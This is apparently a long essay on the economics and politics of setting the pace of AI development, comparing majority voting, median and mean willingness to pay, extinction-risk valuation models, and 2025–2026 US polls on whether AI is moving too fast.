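| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

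When AI brings only money, someone with a curvature close to 1 would accept 18 times as much risk as someone with a curvature of 3. When AI also halves the death rate, the first person would accept only about twice as much risk as the second. Longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer the way money does, so people who disagree about what money is worth can still roughly agree about the value of a cure. How much people's valuations differ therefore depends partly on whether they expect AI to bring them medicine or only income.

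Small differences in curvature can greatly change how much risk is acceptable. In Jones's formula for 10% growth, the maximum acceptable risk is about 36% with the Treasury's curvature of 1.0, but about 15% with 1.3 and about 10% with 1.5, the two higher estimates the Treasury cites.

Suppose five people vote on an AI that would make everyone ten times richer but has a 10% chance of killing everyone. They each consume $40,000 a year and agree on the size of the gain and the risk. One has a curvature of 1, one has 2 and three have 3. With Jones's functions, the first two want the AI and the other three don't, so it loses the vote by three to two.

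The result of the money test depends on who has the right to decide. If the two people who want the AI have a right to it, they would need about $134,000 and $11,000 a year to go without it, while each of the other three would pay at most about $5,000 a year to stop it. The total then favours the AI by $130,000 a year, almost all of it from one person.

Now suppose the three cautious people have a right to keep things as they are. The two supporters could pay them up to $322,000 and $280,000 a year out of their new incomes. But no payment would be enough, so the AI now fails the money test as well as the vote. Even unlimited wealth would raise the cautious people's wellbeing by only about 8%, which doesn't make up for a 10% risk of losing all their wellbeing.

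When some people think the risk is large, mean willingness to pay depends on who has the right to which pace, so even a careful survey couldn't find a single number for it. A society has to assign those rights before it can add up the values. A majority vote doesn't require that decision, since each person is on the same side however the rights are assigned.

### Rich and poor

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on AI, because extra money would do more for them. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% in return for 10% growth. Someone who consumes $40,000 would accept up to 1.7%, and someone who consumes $120,000 would accept only 0.5%. The differences are much smaller with a curvature of 1, where all three would accept between 1.4% and 1.9%.

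Adding up willingness to pay in dollars gives extra weight to the caution of the rich. With a curvature of 2, a year of life is worth $50,000 to someone who consumes $20,000 a year and $2.4 million to someone who consumes $120,000. The second figure is 48 times the first, although the richer person's year contains only a third more wellbeing.

Suppose one step faster raises everyone's consumption by 1% and adds a 0.1% risk of death.

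| Yearly consumption | Gain in income | Cost of the risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $200 | $50 | +$150 |
| $40,000 | $400 | $240 | +$160 |
| $120,000 | $1,200 | $2,400 | −$1,200 |

In a group with two people at $20,000, two at $40,000 and one at $120,000, the step wins the vote by four to one. But the dollar values add up to −$580, so the step fails the money test. Compared with a dollar to someone at $40,000, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone at $20,000 and a ninth as much to someone at $120,000. With these weights, the total is about +$1,390, so a utilitarian would side with the majority.

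The dollar total favoured speed in the example with the AI company shareholder because a rich person stood to make a large profit, but it favours caution here because a rich person has a comfortable life to protect.

Nyborg's *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making* compares adding up people's willingness to pay to shopping abroad. You can compare two prices in kroner without knowing the exchange rate, but you need the rate to compare a price in kroner with one in dollars. Similarly, one person's willingness to pay for different policies shows which they prefer, but you need a rate for converting each person's money into wellbeing before you can add it to someone else's.

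Economists have tried to estimate that rate from surveys of happiness. Nyborg cites a study by Richard Layard and colleagues, which used surveys from 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. They found that when household income rises by 1%, the value of extra income falls by 1.26%. At that rate, an extra dollar is worth about ten times as much to someone who consumes $20,000 as to someone who consumes $120,000.

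Brekke (1993), in *Do Cost-Benefit Analyses favour Environmentalists?*, points out that we could measure everyone's gains and losses in units of the public good instead of dollars. Suppose a richer person gains $1,000 from a faster pace and would pay $20 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. A poorer person loses $200 and would pay $2 to avoid the same risk. In dollars, the faster pace has a net gain of $800. The richer person's gain is worth as much to them as avoiding 50 of those risks, and the poorer person's loss is worth as much to them as avoiding 100, so measured in safety the faster pace has a net loss. Brekke argues that neither unit is more natural than the other, and that using money favours people with a high willingness to pay for the public good.

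US agencies avoid part of this problem by using an average value of life for everyone. This stops the rich from counting for more when a policy saves lives, but the result is no longer the sum of what people would pay. The rich also still count for more on the other side of the comparison, where people's gains and losses in income count in full.

### What governments actually spend

If people valued safety from extinction as highly as these calculations imply, we might expect governments to spend a lot on it. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a published comment on Jones's work, tests this using the example of asteroids. A large enough asteroid could kill everyone, as a misaligned AI could, and one country's efforts to prevent an impact would protect other countries too.

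Chevalier estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that included a successful 2022 test of changing an asteroid's path. She guesses that the programme halved the risk to the country, which lowered the ten-year chance that an asteroid would wipe out the US population by about 12 in a million. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths, at roughly $0.75 million each. This spending implies a value of life a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's calculation uses for a death ten years from now. Chevalier calls this a rough calculation and says that a less favourable view of the technology would raise the implied value.

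The gap between theory and spending is even wider for AI risk. Jones's modelling suggests that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP on reducing that risk, which Gilson (2026) puts at more than $310 billion a year. Jones says the right amount is far more than anyone spends now.

Chevalier offers several explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. They may also struggle to judge very small probabilities, which makes it hard to tell whether a government is doing enough. Each country also has a reason to let others pay, since it would be safer whether or not it contributed.

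If spending is low because people care less about extinction than Jones assumes, the cautious side of the money test is weaker than his figures suggest. If it is low because governments leave the work to each other, people may value safety as highly as he assumes, and the low spending is a failure to act on what they want. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, while 60% put it at the top of the agency's priorities. This suggests that spending isn't low for lack of public support, though respondents weren't asked how much they would pay.

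Jones ran his spending model 10 million times with different assumptions about how large the risk is, how much of it spending could remove and how much a life is worth. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. If each run were a voter with those beliefs, a third of the electorate would want to spend nothing, while others would want to give up a large share of their income.

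### Mean and median in environmental valuation

No one has published a full survey of what people would pay for a different pace of AI, but economists have spent decades asking what they would pay for clean water, wildlife and other public goods.

The best-known case is the *Exxon Valdez*, an oil tanker that spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe a survey they carried out for the state of Alaska. Interviewers visited about a thousand households across the United States, described the damage, and asked whether people would vote for a programme of escort ships to prevent another such spill. They told each household the price it would pay, once, through higher taxes, and this price varied between households.

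The median household would have paid about $30. The mean was $97, or $79 when the analysis allowed for people who would pay nothing. Even the most conservative estimate of the mean was $54. Nearly 30% of households would have paid $5 or less, while about 9% would have paid more than $250.

The median implied a total national value of $2.8 billion, while the two lower estimates of the mean implied $4.9 billion and $7.2 billion. The choice between median and mean could have changed the decision. If the programme had cost $50 per household, only about 40% would have voted for it, even though mean willingness to pay was higher than the cost.

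The amounts people would accept as payment can be skewed too. In an experiment in Wisconsin, the economists Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein offered duck hunters real money for their hunting permits. Hanemann, in *Some Issues in Continuous- and Discrete-Response Contingent Valuation Studies*, estimates from their data that the median hunter would sell for $31, while the mean price was $114. When the researchers asked other hunters the same question without offering money, the median was $83. Surveys that ask how much money people would need to accept faster AI could exaggerate the amount in the same way, and people have far less experience trading the pace of AI than hunters have using their permits.

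In 1984, Michael Hanemann proposed both the mean and the median as ways to summarise such data. In a 1989 comment, the economists Per-Olov Johansson, Bengt Kriström and Karl-Göran Mäler argued for the mean, which a cost-benefit test needs. But the mean is harder to estimate because it depends on the highest values, which surveys reveal the least about.

Hanemann and Kanninen (1996), in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, point out that the median corresponds to a majority vote and that a stricter voting rule has its own statistic. If a change needs a two-thirds majority, the relevant statistic is the highest price that two-thirds of people would pay. They also describe a compromise, which is to divide the population into groups and average the group medians. The result usually lies between the overall median and the mean, and it is less sensitive than the mean to a few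 extreme answers.

Boman (2022), in *The sample median as an estimator*, suggests that the median of people's answers might be useful even to someone who wants to know the mean. If people are unsure what something is worth to them and overstate it in surveys, the average answer will be too high, and the median may be closer to the true average. For AI, this would be a reason to distrust a high survey average, but it wouldn't settle whether the median or the mean should be used to set the pace.

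Hanemann and Kanninen also report a recommendation that treats the choice between mean and median as a matter of rights. Hanemann and two colleagues had suggested using the median willingness to pay for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the mean willingness to accept for damage to natural resources, because the law requires whoever caused the damage to restore everyone harmed to their original position. Their approach would favour the median if we think of faster AI as a public project, and the mean willingness to accept if we think of it as a risk that companies impose on everyone else. A few people whom no payment could satisfy would make that mean infinite.

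## What the majority wants, according to polls

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, and the answers show roughly where the median voter stands. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The median American therefore wants AI to develop more slowly than it seems to be developing now.

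### Where the median voter stands

Suppose 99 people line up by the pace they want, slowest first. As in the poll, 64 of them think AI is developing too fast, 27 think the pace is about right and 8 think it is too slow. The median voter is fiftieth in line and thinks AI is developing too fast, as do all 49 people ahead and the next 14 behind. How far a majority would slow AI down therefore depends on the milder critics of its pace.

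AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats think AI is developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points for the whole sample and wider for Republicans alone, so the median Republican may be content with today's pace. A candidate who must first win a Republican primary has less reason to promise a slowdown than the national figure suggests.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they were optimistic about scientific advances.

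In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely voters chose between policies two at a time, as the members of Black's committee do. The institute campaigns for AI regulation. One option, "standards," would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, and another, a ban, would prohibit systems more powerful than today's.

| Choice | First option | Second option |
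|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Standards beat both alternatives, so they meet Black's criterion for a majority winner, and there is no voting cycle. If a ban is the slowest of the three options and no regulation the fastest, the median voter prefers standards, the middle option.

The results also suggest that few voters have two-peaked preferences. Anyone who ranked standards, the middle option, last of the three would have chosen no regulation over standards, and only 8% did. This supports applying the median voter theorem, although the institute made standards sound attractive by saying that they would stop AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control. Standards that are cheap to meet might also hardly slow AI.

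Other polls seem to show that a majority wants to stop. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that would also ban superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI is safe. In the same survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two percentages add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults supported both.

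A majority can support a pause in polls even if it would choose a moderate slowdown over one. This is consistent with single-peaked preferences, because someone whose favourite option is a moderate slowdown may still prefer a pause to today's pace, and so say yes to a pollster who asks only about a pause.

### How wording changes the result

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Depending on the poll, 55% to 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, and each pollster worded the question differently.

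Poll results also depend on which answers people are allowed to give. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, a February 2026 survey, let people say they were not sure, and 16% did. Only 19% called the pace about right and 2% said it was too slow, both well below the AP-NORC figures. But 63% said "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's 64%. This suggests that some people who call the pace about right or too slow don't have a firm view. If everyone who was unsure didn't vote, 75% of the remaining voters in Pew's survey would say AI is advancing too quickly.

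Two Fox News polls show a larger effect. In December 2025, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm together surveyed 1,001 registered voters for Fox. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) reports that when Fox asked about speed less than two months later, 6 in 10 voters said the use of AI was moving too quickly and 1 in 3 said the pace was about right.

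The 20-point gap probably comes from people who want companies to be careful and believe they are being careful enough, rather than from voters changing their minds. If everyone who said "too quickly" would also have chosen the careful approach, the other 20 points or so of the careful group must have come mainly from people who thought the pace was about right. So the 8 in 10 figure is a poor estimate of how many people want AI to slow down.

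Knowing a sponsor's views is not enough to predict a poll's result. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in New York and was a leading target of the AI industry. Bores might have hoped for a high figure, but half of the voters said AI was moving too fast, which is one of the lowest figures. They also ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. In May, a YouGov poll for *The Economist* put the share who said AI was moving too fast at 71%, according to *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

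Differences of this size affect what we can infer about the mean. Under the conditions of Caplin and Nalebuff's theorem, the mean ideal pace must be slower than today's if well over 63% of people want AI to go slower. The YouGov result is high enough, but Bores's is not. At 50%, even the median voter could be satisfied with the current pace.

Pollsters can also change the result by mentioning a downside. In a May 2025 poll, only 23% of Americans wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs if that meant mistakes along the way, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That wording favours caution because it mentions a downside of speed, whereas a question about falling behind China mentions a downside of caution.

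Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned that risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*, reports a similar preference for safety measures over winning the AI race.

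Voters do care about the lead. In an earlier Change Research survey, from March 2025, a majority supported keeping it and slowing China's AI development. They may most want China to slow down as well, but a question that makes them choose between safety and the lead doesn't offer that option. They may also doubt that faster AI would help against China, in which case they would see no loss in choosing stricter rules. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on two national surveys, found that 43% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, and only 5% expect a positive one.

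Wording even changes which age group looks more cautious. In the Axios poll, 91% of baby boomers favoured slower AI, compared with 74% of Generation Z. The AI Policy Institute found that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But Fox found more support for a slower pace among voters under 30 than among those over 65, and AP-NORC found more concern about speed among the young. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so turnout could move the median in either direction, depending on which of these questions the ballot question most resembles.

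The range is narrower when one pollster asks the same people about the same policy. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and a majority supported it each time, from 59% to 78%. But whether a majority supported a ban on a local data centre depended on the alternative. Support was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

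### A choice experiment in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, chose one from each pair and rated both. This method makes people weigh several features of a policy at once.

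Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers varied these features independently of the respondents' views, they could estimate how much each feature affected respondents' choices.

People chose roughly 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation. This gap of 12 percentage points was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features, and it was similar for proposals about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

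This result doesn't prove that most people prefer safety, because the gap is an average that partly reflects how strongly people hold their preferences. Suppose three respondents choose between pairs of proposals, one aimed at safety and the other at innovation. Two of them mildly prefer innovation but care more about who regulates AI and at what level. The aim decides their choice only when the proposals match on both of those features, which happens in a quarter of pairs. In the other pairs, they are equally likely to choose either aim, so they choose innovation 62.5% of the time overall. The third respondent always chooses safety. Safety then wins 58% of all choices, even though two of the three respondents prefer innovation when the proposals are otherwise the same.

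A choice experiment is therefore closer to a measure of willingness to pay than to a vote in this respect. Polls that ask directly about speed are better evidence of the median voter's position. The experiment shows that safety still matters to people when they also consider other features of a policy.

The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and more modest in India. In China, the gap also favoured safety but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072, against a cut-off of 0.05). If Chinese respondents had no preference on average, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The data are compatible with either no preference or a weak preference for safety in China.

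In the combined data from all seven countries, elites leaned less strongly towards safety. The researchers counted people as elite if they were highly educated, had a high income and held a managerial or professional job. Many politicians and executives fit that description, so people who decide on AI policy may misjudge the median voter if they rely on their own circle.

### Whose median counts

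Most of these polls are about the United States, but American companies' choices also affect people in other countries who can't vote in American elections. A Brazilian translator may lose work to an American model, and a German patient may benefit from a drug the model helped design. If a system escaped human control, the damage might be worldwide.

Suppose the country that builds AI has three voters, with ideal paces of 4, 6 and 8, and the rest of the world has six, with ideals of 1, 2, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The median is 6 if only that country votes and 4 if all nine people vote. Including the rest of the world could instead raise the median, since people in poorer countries may have more to gain from growth.

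The seven-country experiment surveyed about 2,000 people in each country, so its combined figures give Germany about as much weight as India. China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest, have almost four-fifths of the seven countries' total population, so counting every person equally would make the gap smaller than 12 points. The average of national results is also different from the view of the median person in the world, which no good poll has measured.

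One argument for counting only a country's own voters is that they pay its taxes, live under its laws and can remove its government if a policy goes badly. Another is that a world vote would need some authority to hold it and enforce the result. But a majority in one country can impose risks on people elsewhere who never agreed to them, which is hard to defend as democratic. Mean willingness to pay raises the same problem, because an analyst must decide whether to include what foreigners would pay for a slower or faster pace.

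Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international regulation of AI to national regulation. Support for international regulation was weaker in the two leading AI countries. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference.

Even voters who care only about their own country have to think about what other countries will do. Suppose American companies advance at a pace of 10 and a rival country's at 9. If only the United States slows to 5, the most advanced systems still improve at a pace of 9. A voter who wants the whole world to move at 5 might reject this slowdown but support a treaty that binds both countries. The median voter's preferred pace can therefore depend on whether the country slows down alone or with others, and a poll question about whether AI is "too fast" doesn't distinguish between the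 two.

Polls within the United States also sample different populations. AP-NORC and Pew surveyed adults, Fox surveyed registered voters and the AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters. The median voter theorem applies to people who vote, so likely voters are the right group for predicting a referendum. All adults are a better group for finding out what the public wants, although this still excludes children, who will live with the results longest.

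### What "too fast" leaves out

People who answer "too fast" range from those who would like slightly fewer new models to those who would shut down every AI laboratory. The table shows two imaginary countries, each with 99 voters, that would both give the same answers as the AP-NORC sample.

| Preferred pace | Voters in country A | Voters in country B |
|---|---|---|
| A complete stop | 5 | 20 |
| Half of today's pace | 10 | 35 |
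| Nine-tenths of today's pace | 49 | 9 |
| Today's pace | 27 | 27 |
| Faster than today | 8 | 8 |

The median voter wants nine-tenths of today's pace in country A and half of it in country B. If voters choose whichever pace is closer to their ideal, a proposal to halve the pace would lose by 84 votes to 15 in country A and win by 55 to 44 in country B. Both countries would fit the CBS finding that people want to slow AI but not stop it. To tell them apart, a pollster would need to ask about slowdowns of different sizes.

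Poll questions about China mention a downside for the country, but not one that people can compare with their household budget. In the *Exxon Valdez* survey, the interviewers told each household what the programme would cost it. A pollster could do the same for AI by asking some people whether they would support a one-year delay if it cost their household $100, and others if it cost $500 or $1,000. The cost at which support fell to half would be the median willingness to pay for the delay.

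Some people may think AI is developing too fast only because the rules haven't kept up. The company leaders who called for a slowdown gave this reason, and many voters may agree. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, 68% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Better rules might satisfy some of them even if AI kept developing at today's pace. Others may be thinking of a particular use of AI. In Annenberg's earlier survey, from February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, but in the summer survey 58% expected a negative effect on jobs and only 12% a positive one. Someone who expects both better medical research and harm to jobs could say AI is developing too fast and still want faster progress in medicine.

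**Perceived and actual pace.** People judge the pace they believe AI has, which may differ from its actual pace. Suppose a voter wants a pace of 6 and tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast because she thinks its pace is 8. If the actual pace is 5, a slowdown would move the pace further from what she wants. If it is 12, she would want a larger cut than she realises. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that a slight majority of Americans think AI is developing faster than they expected. Some may be reacting to the surprise and might object less once they are used to the pace.

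Individual views about AI also change from month to month, more than the totals show. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its surveys, about four months apart. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between each person's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Many people had changed their answer, and the changes largely cancelled out. The median can therefore be more stable than individual opinions.

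Public opinion isn't always steady. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. People may be slower to change their minds about AI's general effect on the country than about something a company wants to build nearby, and a vote on pace would probably be about a specific proposal of that kind.

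## Which side cares more

More Americans want slower AI development than want today's pace or a faster one. The majority would still lose the money test if the minority cared enough more about the result. Suppose M people would pay an average of a dollars each for a slower pace, and N people would pay an average of b dollars each to prevent it. The total favours the minority when N × b is larger than M × a, which means

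b / a > M / N.

M / N is the break-even intensity ratio, which is how many times more the average minority member must care than the average majority member before the total favours the minority.

### The break-even ratios

In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 64% of people called AI's pace too fast, 27% called it about right and 8% called it too slow. Suppose the 64% would pay an average of $100 a year for a slower pace. If the alternative is today's pace, the other 35% would need to average more than $183 to outbid them, which is 64/35, or 1.83, times as much. If the alternative is a faster pace and the middle 27% are indifferent, the remaining 8% would need to average more than $800, or 8 times as much.

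These figures hold only if everyone who says "too fast" would gain from the particular slowdown on offer. A large slowdown could go further than the milder critics want, and some of them would then oppose it. The first ratio also holds only if everyone who calls the pace about right would lose from a slowdown. The second holds only if these people are indifferent between a faster and a slower pace, which is unlikely. If all 27 preferred the faster pace, the second ratio would fall from 8 to 1.83. If they all preferred the slower one, it would rise to 91/8, or about 11.

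The total could tip towards keeping today's pace even if only some of the minority cared more than the majority. If the 27 who like today's pace cared as much as the majority, the 8 who want to go faster would each have to care 4.6 times as much.

In other polls, the minority would have to care even more strongly to outweigh the majority. The Pew figures in the table come from Pew's February 2026 survey. The last row comes from *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a 2026 presentation by Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests political messages for Democrats.

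| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Ratio, slower against today's pace | Ratio, slower against faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1.8 | 8 |
| Pew Research Center | 63% | 19% | 2% | 3.0 | 32 |
| Blue Rose Research | 57% | 26% | 2% | 2.0 | 29 |

The last column is unstable because so few people want AI to go faster. Pew's 2% could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5% before rounding, so rounding alone could put the ratio anywhere between 25 and 42. YouGov (2026) found 71% for slower and 2% for faster in a May poll, a ratio of about 36. The ratio of slower to today's pace is more stable, and more useful because a vote would probably be on a proposal to slow down.

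A few years ago the cautious side was the minority. AI Impacts, a research group that collected early surveys on AI, lists a Public First poll in which 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. People who wanted a slowdown were outnumbered 50 to 33, so they would have had to be willing to pay, on average, about 1.5 times as much as their opponents to win on mean willingness to pay.

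### How to measure intensity

In *Who cares?* (2024), Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten define the intensity of someone's preference for a policy by how likely they are to make sacrifices to get it, such as donating money or protesting. To find out which kind of survey question best predicts such behaviour, they randomly assigned 3,551 US citizens to one of three questionnaires in October 2018. All three covered the same ten issues, which included gun control, abortion and the minimum wage but not AI.

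- The first used ordinary agreement scales, known as Likert items. People said whether they favoured or opposed a policy, and whether they did so a great deal, moderately or a little.
- The second added a question about how important the issue was to them personally, from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers multiplied the two answers together.
- The third was a quadratic-voting survey. Each person had 100 credits with which to buy votes for or against the ten policies, and the price rose with the square of the number of votes, so that three votes on one issue cost nine credits.

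The researchers then gave people chances to act. They entered everyone in a lottery with 40 prizes of $100 and asked how much of a prize each person would give to a group campaigning for or against gun control or immigration. Four months later they went back to 1,569 of the respondents, who could write to senators about real bills on abortion and the minimum wage. The respondents could also take money away from a stranger who had supported groups in favour of immigration and against gun control.

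All three questionnaires predicted behaviour to some extent, the quadratic-voting survey most consistently. People at opposite ends of the ordinary scale on gun control gave different amounts to campaign groups. The importance question widened this predicted difference by about $7, and the quadratic-voting survey by about $20. In the later tasks, answers to the quadratic-voting survey were linked at least twice as strongly to behaviour as answers on the ordinary scale, while the importance question strengthened that link by at most half.

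The quadratic-voting survey wasn't always clearly better. Under a different statistical model, it was hardly better than the ordinary scale at predicting letters about the minimum wage. In the smaller second wave, its lead over the importance question could have been chance.

The ordinary scale does worse mainly because people bunch at its ends. Most respondents said they strongly favoured gun control, including many who gave nothing to the campaign for it. People can claim to feel strongly about every issue on such a scale, and some may do so because their party expects it. With a fixed budget of credits, someone who uses many on an issue they don't care about has fewer left for the issues they do. If poll respondents are asked only whether AI is moving too fast, the scale is even coarser, since people who would give up a month's pay for a slower pace give the same answer as people who would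 give up nothing.

Cavaillé and her colleagues also found signs of self-interest that barely showed on the ordinary scale. Nearly everyone strongly supported equal pay for men and women, but people who bought more votes for it were more likely to be women, who stand to gain from it directly. A similar survey on the pace of AI development might show that shareholders, or workers in jobs exposed to AI, care much more about it than their answers to ordinary polls suggest.

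It would not give us the number that the break-even ratio requires, though, because it doesn't show how much one person cares compared with another. Everyone gets the same 100 credits, so someone who cares deeply about all ten issues looks just like someone who cares a little about all ten. The credits only show how much a person cares about one issue compared with the other nine. Money allows comparisons between people, but it gives the rich more weight.

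### What issue rankings can show

The usual evidence that the cautious majority doesn't care much comes from polls about which issues matter most to voters. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted from 29 May to 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

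These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI among their top two issues, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the figure was about 5%, a gap that rounding could explain. Thinking that AI will probably kill everyone hardly seems to affect whether people rank it as a top issue. Either the belief doesn't influence their other opinions, or issue rankings are a poor measure of how much people care about a danger. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs favour a version of the first explanation, arguing that the danger will stay theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly.

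Other rankings are similar. AI came 29th out of 39 issues in the Blue Rose presentation, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people after the November 2026 elections what had driven their vote, AI came last, with 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

The share who call AI important depends heavily on how many issues people can name. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% put it first or second. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) found that 16% named it as a policy priority, more than twice the share in the previous December. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which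 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85% for the economy.

None of these percentages measures what people would pay. Suppose one voter would pay $3,000 a year for a lower cost of living, $2,000 for better health care and $1,000 for slower AI. Another would pay $20 for slower AI and less than that for anything else the government might do. If a survey asked both for their single biggest issue, only the second would name AI, even though the first would pay more to slow it.

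Ranking AI low does limit how much someone would pay for their preferred pace of AI development, because a person who ranks living costs above AI presumably values progress on living costs more. But the limit is high, since a family might pay thousands of dollars a year for a lower cost of living. By comparison, if each member of the majority would pay $100 a year, members of the minority would have to pay an average of $183 each to match them.

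People may also leave AI off a list of voting issues because their vote can't do much about it. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans think either main party would handle AI better. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI will choose between them on something else, however much AI worries them. On the day that AI supposedly drove 1% of votes, people could vote directly on a related question in 41 local ballot contests on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Those results show that a low-ranked issue can still produce lopsided votes, though not how strongly the voters felt.

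People may also be willing to pay a lot to avoid a risk they seldom think about. Jones points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP during the Covid pandemic in response to a risk of death of around 0.3%. With output of $85,000 per person, that is about $3,400 each. Americans accepted this loss when the danger was immediate, and we can't tell from an issue poll what they would accept to avoid a danger that most of them still regard as remote.

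Even if low rankings did mean low willingness to pay, they would not show that the minority cares more. The 94% of voters in The Argument's poll who left AI out of their top two must include most people on both sides. If everyone cared half as much about the pace of AI, both sides' totals would halve, and the result of the money test would not change. Only a poll that reported importance separately for people who want slower AI and people who want faster AI could help show which side cares more, and none of these polls did.

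### How strongly each side answers

Some surveys let us compare how strongly the two sides feel. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that wants stricter rules for AI companies. They asked people to choose the word or phrase closest to their view of AI. Among voters, 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting".

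Half of the people with a negative view chose the stronger of the two negative answers, while just over a quarter of those with a positive view chose the stronger positive one. If a mild answer counts as 1 and a strong answer as 2, the negative side averages 1.5 and the positive side 1.3. If a strong answer counts as 10, the averages are 5.6 and 3.5. As long as "a big threat" and "exciting" count equally, the negative side cares more per person whatever value above 1 we give them. The positive side would then fall well short of its break-even ratio of 71/29, or 2.4.

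The two answers may not reflect equally strong feelings. Somebody with a million dollars in AI shares can't choose anything stronger than "exciting". The answers also concern AI in general rather than its pace.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment to test whether people would vote on their opinions. They told each respondent that a Republican or a Democratic candidate held one of three positions, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Support for making AI companies liable for harms to children attracted voters from both parties. The other two positions, limiting state AI laws and speeding up permits for data-centre power, favoured the industry and attracted few voters overall. However, Republicans in Democratic-leaning states favoured Republican candidates who wanted to limit state laws. Toscano and Stone advise caution about what people say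 they would do at an election.

In the AP-NORC poll in September, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. But people could call every goal important, so these answers have the weakness that Cavaillé and her colleagues found in ordinary scales.

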